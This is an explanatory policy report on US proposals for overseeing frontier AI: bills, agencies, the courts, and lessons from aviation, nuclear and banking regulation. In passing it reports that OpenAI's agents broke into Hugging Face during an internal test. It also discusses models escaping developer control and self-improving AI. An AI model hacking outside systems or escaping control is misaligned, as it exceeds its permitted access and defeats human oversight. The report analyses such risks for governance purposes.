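# Institutional design for frontier AI oversight: courts, expert agencies and public input

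## The decisions oversight has to make, and who could make them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The same model can write software, answer a chemistry question and operate a computer on someone's behalf, and not even its developers can list in advance everything it will be able to do. Few companies can afford to train one, and the main developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

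Because the frontier keeps moving, a law needs a fixed threshold, and legislators usually set it by the amount of computing used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, sets it at 10^26 operations, counting the first training run and any substantial modification afterwards. The bill then sorts developers by revenue and AI spending, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July 2026 text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Over the preceding 36 months, a "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, plus others.

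Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defends a size threshold on other grounds. In 2023, she and two colleagues proposed a national registry of large models, with a threshold just above the largest model of the time. They meant the threshold to mark the point beyond which a government no longer knows what companies are building, whether or not danger starts there.

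A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. Under the July bill, a framework would have to cover risk thresholds and tests, the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the response to incidents, and decisions about releasing the model and using it inside the company. The bill defines a "catastrophic" risk, the kind a framework must address, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help someone make or release a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

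A company that writes its own framework also interprets it, runs the tests and decides whether it passed. Other industries work differently. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, compares AI with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars into walls, publishes what it learns and sets national standards. Hadfield explains why regulators cannot simply copy that for AI. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and predict its behaviour from public science. The most advanced AI models are held inside private companies and protected by trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, and academic and public-sector researchers cannot rebuild the largest ones to experiment on them.

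### Six decisions

Oversight covers several jobs that different people could do. One is setting the standard, which means deciding how much risk is too much and what a developer must do about it. Another is examining the developer by reading its internal results, running new tests, and checking whether staff follow its published framework. A third is deciding whether to allow or stop a model, which can come up during training, before release, or long after release if a fault appears.

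When things go wrong, someone has to decide how to punish the breach and how to compensate the injured, two decisions that people often confuse. A regulator can punish a breach that hurt no one, such as a company's failure to file a report, but compensation requires a victim, a sum of money and some account of who caused the harm. The last decision is how to revise the rules, which in this field may be needed every year. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, for instance, would let an official raise the bill's computing and revenue thresholds. Trahan's office mentions no power to lower them, which would matter if better training methods produced models with dangerous abilities that fell below the thresholds.

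These decisions depend on one another. An official who can stop a model but can't see its test results has to guess whether to stop it, and a court that awards damages needs some standard of proper conduct by which to judge the defendant.

### Agencies, courts and two kinds of law

Public law governs what the state may do and what it may demand of people and companies. Private law governs claims between private parties, such as a suit for breach of contract or for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care). A frontier developer can face both over the same event if the state fines it and the people it hurt sue.

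A legislature can make some of the six decisions itself by passing a statute that sets a standard or bans a technology outright. It cannot test models week by week, so it usually creates an expert agency, a public body with specialist staff, and gives it defined powers by statute. The agency makes general rules through rulemaking. In the United States, it normally publishes a draft and invites comment first. It applies the rules to particular companies through orders and licences. If the statute is broad enough, the agency can set the standard, examine developers, stop models, punish breaches and revise the rules. Courts usually decide compensation.

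Courts can become involved in two ways. The first is judicial review, in which a company or a citizen challenges an agency's action and the court asks whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. Judges also have to decide how far to respect the agency's own judgment, which is called deference. The second way is a private lawsuit, in which a court decides whether one party owes another money and can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Over the years, rulings on what counts as reasonable care add up to a standard that no legislature wrote. But courts have to wait for somebody to bring a case. They also have no laboratories of their own, so they learn about a model from the documents and experts that the parties present.

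Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, and much of the debate in Congress is about how much preemption to allow. Governments can also license private bodies to do the examining, as several pending bills propose.

### Four tests, and why they conflict

Four tests help in comparing these bodies. A body is technically competent if the people deciding understand the model and the evidence about it. It is fast enough if it can act before the harm occurs. It is independent if it can decide against the company's interests, and also against the wishes of politicians who favour or dislike the company. It is accountable if the public can find out what it decided and why, challenge the decision, and eventually replace the people who made it.

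Suppose government testers find that a model already on sale will guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. An official could order the developer to switch it off immediately and keep the reasons secret, because revealing them would help an attacker. The order would be fast and based on the testers' work, but outsiders could not tell whether the finding was sound or whether the official was favouring a competitor.

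Now suppose the law requires an open hearing first. The developer responds to the evidence, outside experts question the testers, and a judge publishes the reasons for the decision. The public can then check the decision, but reaching it might take four months. During that time the model stays on sale, and anyone who reads the hearing transcript can learn what the model can do.

No statutory wording can remove the conflict entirely. The July text of the FRONTIER Act handles it by putting a provisional order first. The order expires after 45 days, and the developer can ask for an expedited hearing. Accountability therefore comes late, which may be acceptable for a short order but is much less so for a long one.

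Other pairs of tests conflict too. An official whom nobody can dismiss is independent, but that protection also prevents voters from holding her accountable. The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, so a regulator that hires for competence may lose independence. The importance of each test also varies by decision. Speed matters far more for stopping a model than for compensating its victims, which is a reason to doubt that one body should make all six decisions.

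### Who holds which power in December 2026

Congress has passed no statute that sets safety standards for frontier models. The federal unit with the most relevant skill is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this autumn. It tests models and writes guidance but cannot compel anyone. Zoë Baird, who advised the previous commerce secretary on technology, points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) that the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), builds consensus standards and is not a regulator. In October, the centre and two security agencies developed ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

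The centre is also weak by the other tests. The Associated Press reports that it has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The AP also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its safety reports, which prompted questions from Congress in August. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it money and attention, an argument that has some force given its small budget.

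The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, sits above CAISI. Its adoption of a charter on 15 October started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies received a stern warning against late notification of incidents and that the task force's first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The task force works mainly through a voluntary accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord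 on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) quotes softer wording on boards of directors, under which each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

It is harder to tell who decides on release. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a framework through which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If he is right, the executive branch already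 decides which models may be released, but outsiders can neither read its criteria nor check his claim without the text.

The binding rules come from three states:

- California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.
- New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.
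- Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June 2026. Trahan's office groups it with the other two as a closely related frontier-safety law.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compares state bills up to June. It finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while the modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, became law. So the states have mostly made the companies' own promises compulsory. Developers still write the frameworks, and public officials receive the reports.

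### The bills in Congress after the elections

Several members of Congress wrote bills after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in the summer, and the November elections changed those bills' prospects. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new Congress sits from January, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Trump, who dislikes anything that might slow the industry, can still veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so with full attendance it would need every Democrat plus about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

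The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has the longest history, began in June as a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July the two introduced a narrower bill, with four cosponsors, that was still aimed at the three state frontier laws. Trahan has since revised it, reportedly so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not signed on to the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking.

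Two rival bills appeared around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three bills have the same basic structure: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and government power to block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) do the examining.

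| Bill | Sponsors | Stage in early December 2026 | Who examines | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | July bill introduced; revised version published | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce secretary, by emergency order (July text) |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Introduced | Licensed private verifiers | Government, whose approval a developer needs before release |
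| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary |
| American AI Security Act | Reps. Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | In House committees | NSA, in 30 days with a possible 30 more | NSA, through recommendations the developer must generally adopt |

Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain in capability, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the rest would wait 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider that delay its biggest fault. They rate FRONTIER the weakest, and it contains no binding federal safety standards. Gottheimer and Lawler's proposal presses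 the government to finish its reviews on time, because a developer may release its model if the government misses the deadline.

Other proposals would write a single decision into statute. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Democrat and a Republican, would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, Sens. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reworking a 2023 bill of theirs. Drafts reportedly made companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

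The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that, as of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on preemption or on which of these ideas belong in a final law. They also had not settled who would write the law. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, declined to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

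## An expert agency for frontier AI

Congress has often had agencies with their own specialists regulate dangerous technologies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a similar body for AI. It would have five members, on the view that a group deliberates more and hears more perspectives than a single head. After recent Supreme Court rulings, a president could probably dismiss the members at will. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for something smaller, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security appointed by the commerce secretary.

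Either kind of regulator would take a developer through much the same steps, and a weakness at one step tends to undermine the later ones.

### From the threshold to the recall

The agency has to know whom it regulates, and the proposed computing thresholds differ by a factor of ten. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), keeps the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a test of $100 million spent on training in the past year. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for government action would start at 10^25, but only for companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

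Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. Yet it also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold to capture the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would sometimes mean lowering it. Under ARI's proposal, the regulator would adjust the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

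Coverage also depends on where a model is running. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that a company offers to outsiders, and incidents that happen outside structured testing. Based on the facts in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill apparently would not have covered the breach that prompted it, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test using an unreleased model.

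The agency also needs information that developers would rather keep private. Published safety frameworks and reports supply some of it, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that, under OpenAI's June proposal, the developer would write the framework, write the report and decide what to redact. A yearly audit would not fix this, because the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, not whether the report is complete. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions. ARI would add quarterly filings on how far a company has automated its own AI research, modelled on the reports that public companies send to securities regulators. These would include the share of computing devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a human examined. Developers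 would also have to file within four business days of a major change.

Standards come from rulemaking. Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act orders three sets of rules, each due 180 days after enactment:

- minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the Under Secretary must then review every year
- the licensing and supervision of private verifiers
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to trigger new duties

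The framework rules would govern which subjects a developer has to address, but they need not set how much risk it may run. The bill defines the level of mitigation as "acceptable" when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. To apply that definition, a verifier would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and weigh it against benefits such as faster drug discovery. Section 3 leaves the method to the rules and to the verifiers' own plans.

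The 180-day deadline looks optimistic, because the Under Secretary would have to hire a staff, publish drafts, take public comment and answer it. Khan compares the task with carrying out a 2022 statute on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that statute, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

Examiners then have to look at both the model and the company. As ARI explains, testing a model can show that it passed a danger threshold and the company didn't respond, while inspecting the company can show that nobody ran the tests. The agency then decides whether to approve the model, if it has that power, and monitors models already in use. Recall can be easier for AI than for cars, since a developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours. But if the developer has published the model's weights,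 anyone may have a copy. Khan adds that the developer can then no longer observe incidents, so requiring it to report them achieves little.

### Approval, licences and resident examiners

Existing agencies use different tools, and approval before release is the best known. A drug company must notify the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The company then runs trials, usually in three phases that grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA approves the drug if the agency finds the drug safe for its intended use and well-controlled trials provide substantial evidence that it works. The agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for most new drugs, and within six months for urgent ones. Afterwards, the manufacturer reports side effects and must get approval for major changes in how it makes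 the drug.

The FAA approves a design, then the factory, then each aircraft. When a manufacturer modifies an existing type, the agency can amend the old certificate and focus on the changes. If a fault appears in service, the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

Both systems are designed for products whose danger begins when they leave the company. But an AI model can do harm before release if its developer uses it for internal coding and research. Both systems also depend on accepted tests, such as clinical trials for drugs. For AI, Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of better AI), and no settled method even for cyber and biological capabilities. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it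 is harder to understand why they act as they do.

Frequent updates are a smaller obstacle to review than they seem. In 2022 Congress let makers of medical devices, including devices that run on AI, submit a plan for future changes. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. A frontier AI regulator could approve routine updates in a similar way and require a full review only when a model gains a new ability or loses a safeguard, though someone would still have to notice the new ability.

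The NRC licenses a facility and its operator. Its staff review the reactor design, the site and the operator's qualifications before the plant may run, and at least two resident inspectors then work at each plant. An AI licence on this pattern could apply before training starts, so it would cover internal use from the beginning, and it would stay in force from one model to the next. But a reactor stays in one place and does one thing, and engineers can list the ways its core might overheat and estimate the odds of each. An AI developer can spread training over several data centres, and any danger comes from the model's abilities, which inspecting a building would not reveal.

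The Federal Reserve examines the largest banks through standing teams. Examiners read internal reports, question managers, assign confidential ratings and tell the bank to correct weaknesses before anything goes wrong. The bank does not need permission for each loan. This approach suits frontier AI better, since examiners could see unreleased models, follow updates as they happen, and judge how a company manages risk without relying on one pass-or-fail test. ARI models its own oversight team on the Federal Reserve.

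However, an agency can find a problem and still fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that examiners had not made the bank act quickly enough. Those examiners could use figures such as the bank's ratio of capital to assets, whereas an examiner at an AI company would have no comparable figure that everyone accepts.

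### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA authorizes some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. This practice, called delegation, was central to the inquiries into the 737 MAX.

In 2012 Boeing applied to certify the MAX as an amended version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail stabilizer, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

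A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS. Between the crashes, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

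The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 blamed both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing had withheld a test result in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, rather than the usually assumed four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents who did delegated work reported undue pressure.

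The FAA had a practical reason to delegate certification work. In March 2019 its acting head told senators that bringing all certification inside the agency would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020, giving the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees act on its behalf and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The wider safety record also counts in the FAA's favour, since US airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash.

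AI regulators would have less reason than the FAA to delegate because of a staff shortage. There are roughly five frontier developers, and Khan argues that with so few, the government could examine them itself, perhaps sooner than it could build a private industry to do it. But a staff shortage was only part of the FAA's trouble. Despite decades of experience with aircraft, it did not understand the one component that mattered, because the people who understood it worked for Boeing. An AI agency would start with much less experience and depend on the developers even more.

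### What nuclear licensing cost

NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing an application of about 12,000 pages to have a design certified. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the application for review in March 2017, finished the technical review in August 2020 and issued the final certification in January 2023. That November, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the first plant after its target power price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

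Critics of the NRC can cite the physicist Bernard Cohen, who argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that "regulatory ratcheting" had driven up the cost of nuclear plants, because officials kept adding requirements and seldom removed any. He wrote that between the early and late 1970s the rules increased the steel in a plant of a given size by 41% and the piping by 50%. The rules also changed for plants already under construction, so crews tore out finished work while interest on the loans kept growing. He estimated that ratcheting quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation.

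Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, put less of the blame on regulators. They broke down US costs over five decades and found that "soft" factors, such as the supervision of labour, accounted for more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. In recent plants, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

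The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia fit this second account. The NRC licensed them in just under four years, but they came into service about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than $30 billion instead of the estimated $14 billion or so. Work had begun before engineers finished the detailed design, and Westinghouse, the supplier, went bankrupt in 2017. Still, the two explanations overlap. Strict inspection requirements slow workers and add supervisors, so some of what looks like poor management may be an indirect effect of regulation. The NRC plainly caused some of the cost increase, though probably less than its harshest critics claim.

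The NRC also has an incentive to be too cautious, because the public blames a regulator for a meltdown but not for a plant that a company decided not to build. In 2024 Congress ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and in 2025 the president told it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk is awkward, but it could counter a similar incentive in AI oversight, because whoever applies it must count the benefits lost when a model stays unreleased.

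### The rival proposals

Developers, advocates and members of Congress have drawn different lessons from these agencies. In late September Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the most interventionist of the agency plans. It would create a federal agency to write and enforce safety rules, and independent auditors inside every frontier company would report directly to that agency, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. The plan would also ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's (2026) *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*.

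| Proposal | Who examines | Can the government stop a model? | Models used inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI | No, it recommends changes | Periodic outside assessments |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | An evaluator the developer engages, perhaps later the government | Yes, possibly only through a court | Risk reports cover the substantially riskier ones |
| ARI | Government examiners | Yes, with prompt court review of emergency orders | Same standards as released models |
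| Khanna, September 2026 | Auditors inside each company | Yes, with criminal penalties for knowingly deploying an unauthorized system | Ban on self-improving AI until safeguards exist |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifiers | Yes, by emergency order | Frameworks must cover decisions on internal use |

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the centre had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would make the decision and publish both the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan grants that this design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. She thinks publicity and later lawsuits might be enough to discipline developers over ordinary risks,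 but neither would undo a catastrophe. She considers the deadline a worse problem, because the evaluation requirement would be weakest when the agency was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

The bills from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar set the opposite default. They would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. If Congress underfunded the department, the pause would continue. This shifts the risk of an understaffed agency to developers from the public, who bear it under OpenAI's rule.

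Khan describes Anthropic's framework as an FAA-style regime, because the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. The likeness is only partial. The FAA has to approve a design before the aircraft enters service, whereas Anthropic's developer would test its own model, engage an outside evaluator and publish the results. The agency would then look for four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
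- The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the outcome.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a shorter summary of the proposals, says that such authority should go beyond current law and the bills then in Congress.

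Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, one of which would bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. If the agency's testers found a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed, the agency could act only if it could also fault the evaluator's qualifications or access. Anthropic hopes that a government body will eventually be able to do the evaluator's job, which would close much of this gap.

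ARI would start with government examiners, who would assess whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI would never let a private body make the second judgment. The statute would list five kinds of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control, and the regulator could add to the list but not shorten it. Each framework would have to state in advance the conditions under which development or deployment stops. If the examiners and the company disagreed over whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they resolved the dispute. The government could also issue emergency orders, which would lapse after 72 hours unless it went to court.

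ARI presents its proposal partly as a replacement for a less orderly arrangement. Its blueprint claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier releases, using criteria the administration has not specified. This claim matches Conner's description and is just as hard to check.

The FRONTIER Act most resembles OpenAI's blueprint in its reliance on disclosure, but it gives the government an emergency power that OpenAI would withhold. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

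### Staff, pace and incumbents

House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued that regulation makes little sense because Congress knows less about frontier AI than the people building it. The standard reply is to create an agency with the expertise that legislators lack, but the agency would first have to hire the experts. Ordinary federal pay stops a little below $200,000 a year, far less than a senior researcher earns at a frontier company. OpenAI suggests using the fast-track hiring powers that Congress gave to the government's semiconductor programme. Khan replies that these powers would speed up hiring without closing the pay gap. Khan adds that most recruits would come from the companies the agency examines, so it would need rules on recusal and on moving back into industry.

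Congress has solved a version of this problem before by letting banking regulators set their own pay scales. ARI proposes something similar, perhaps through the special pay and hiring powers of a national laboratory. The budget need not be enormous, because testing a finished model costs far less than training one. Khan reads the June draft by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, which is ten times its present budget and about a tenth of the NRC's. Most of the money would go to scarce specialists and classified computer systems.

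Funding for CAISI has been slow to arrive. In June, a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that neither that bill nor any other from the same package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorization only permits spending.

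Rules can also go out of date before they take effect. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, goes further in an opinion article from his House office, arguing that testing is too unreliable for rules based on it to be very reassuring, since a skilled criminal can get past a model's safeguards with the right prompts. He thinks government should referee the industry rather than regulate it. Unreliable tests are a good reason not to treat a test result as proof of safety, but a weaker argument against resident examiners, who can read incident logs and ask why a company overruled its own safety staff.

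ARI proposes to keep up with the pace of change through a regular cycle in which minimum standards rise as practice improves and never fall. Cohen's account of nuclear power makes this worrying, since a requirement that turns out to be useless could become permanent. ARI's proposal partly addresses this risk. The regulator could relax a technical standard if advances in safety made it unnecessary, provided that the public's margin of safety did not shrink. But without an agreed way to measure that margin, a cautious official would probably leave the old requirement in place. The whole system would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

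The remaining objection is that regulation protects the companies that ask for it. When Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance. The framework's thresholds exempt nearly every start-up, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford an evaluator. Khan still sees a barrier for growing companies about to enter the frontier tier, and how much it matters depends on what compliance costs. If it costs a few million dollars, few companies will notice. If it costs $500 million, as it did for NuScale, some would stay below the threshold or sell themselves to a company already above it.

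Large developers could gain a subtler advantage by helping to write the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the companies, using data they supply. Khan considers this the most durable source of influence in the plan, because whoever defines the measure decides in practice what counts as dangerous, however neutral the statute is. She accepts that the agency needs the companies' knowledge, but she would require it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text.

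## Protecting the regulator from politics and industry

Any official who can block a frontier model will come under pressure from the president, members of Congress and the companies. American law has a standard design for protecting agencies from political pressure, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, is the usual example. Since 1914 the FTC has had five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to one party. They serve staggered seven-year terms, so a new president inherits most of the commissioners. By statute, the president may dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

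The rest of the design depends on that last rule, for-cause removal protection, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor explains in her dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can undo the party balance by firing the other party's members, and can cut short a seven-year term at any time. Trump did this at the FTC in March 2025, when he fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

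The Supreme Court had approved the design in 1935, in a case about William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner who was not a neutral expert. He was a former Republican congressman with close connections to lumber companies hurt by an FTC investigation, and he accused the commission of spreading "Socialistic propaganda." Franklin Roosevelt fired him without giving a cause, Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court sided unanimously with the estate. It held that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power, because its work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and that Congress could therefore limit the president's control over it. Congress later used similar designs for dozens of agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

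### The two decisions of 29 June 2026

Slaughter sued to get her job back and lost six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts began with Article II of the Constitution, which vests the executive power in one president. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and that voters hold the president responsible for what those subordinates do, so the president must be able to dismiss them. He relied on the First Congress, which set up the first departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president could remove their heads, and on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about a postmaster in Oregon.

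Roberts then held that today's FTC exercises executive power each time it writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, or sues for penalties in federal court. The only part of *Humphrey's Executor* that survives is the idea that the leaders of a body with no executive power may be protected from removal. An AI regulator with the powers in most current proposals, such as making binding rules or fining developers, would clearly exercise executive power, as the FTC does.

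Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, read the same history differently. The Constitution doesn't mention removal, and in her view the debate of 1789 settled only that the president could remove officers when Congress had set no limits. She argued that stability and impartial administration are also constitutional values, and that presidents already influenced the FTC by naming its chair and shaping its budget. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies on the 1935 precedent, and she thought that was reason enough to keep it.

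Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies broad powers to write rules and judge disputes, apparently because it expected their leaders to have some independence. Presidents now control those powers, and Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto and take them back. Gorsuch wants courts to cut back the powers, so a new AI agency with a vague mandate could also face a challenge to the breadth of its powers.

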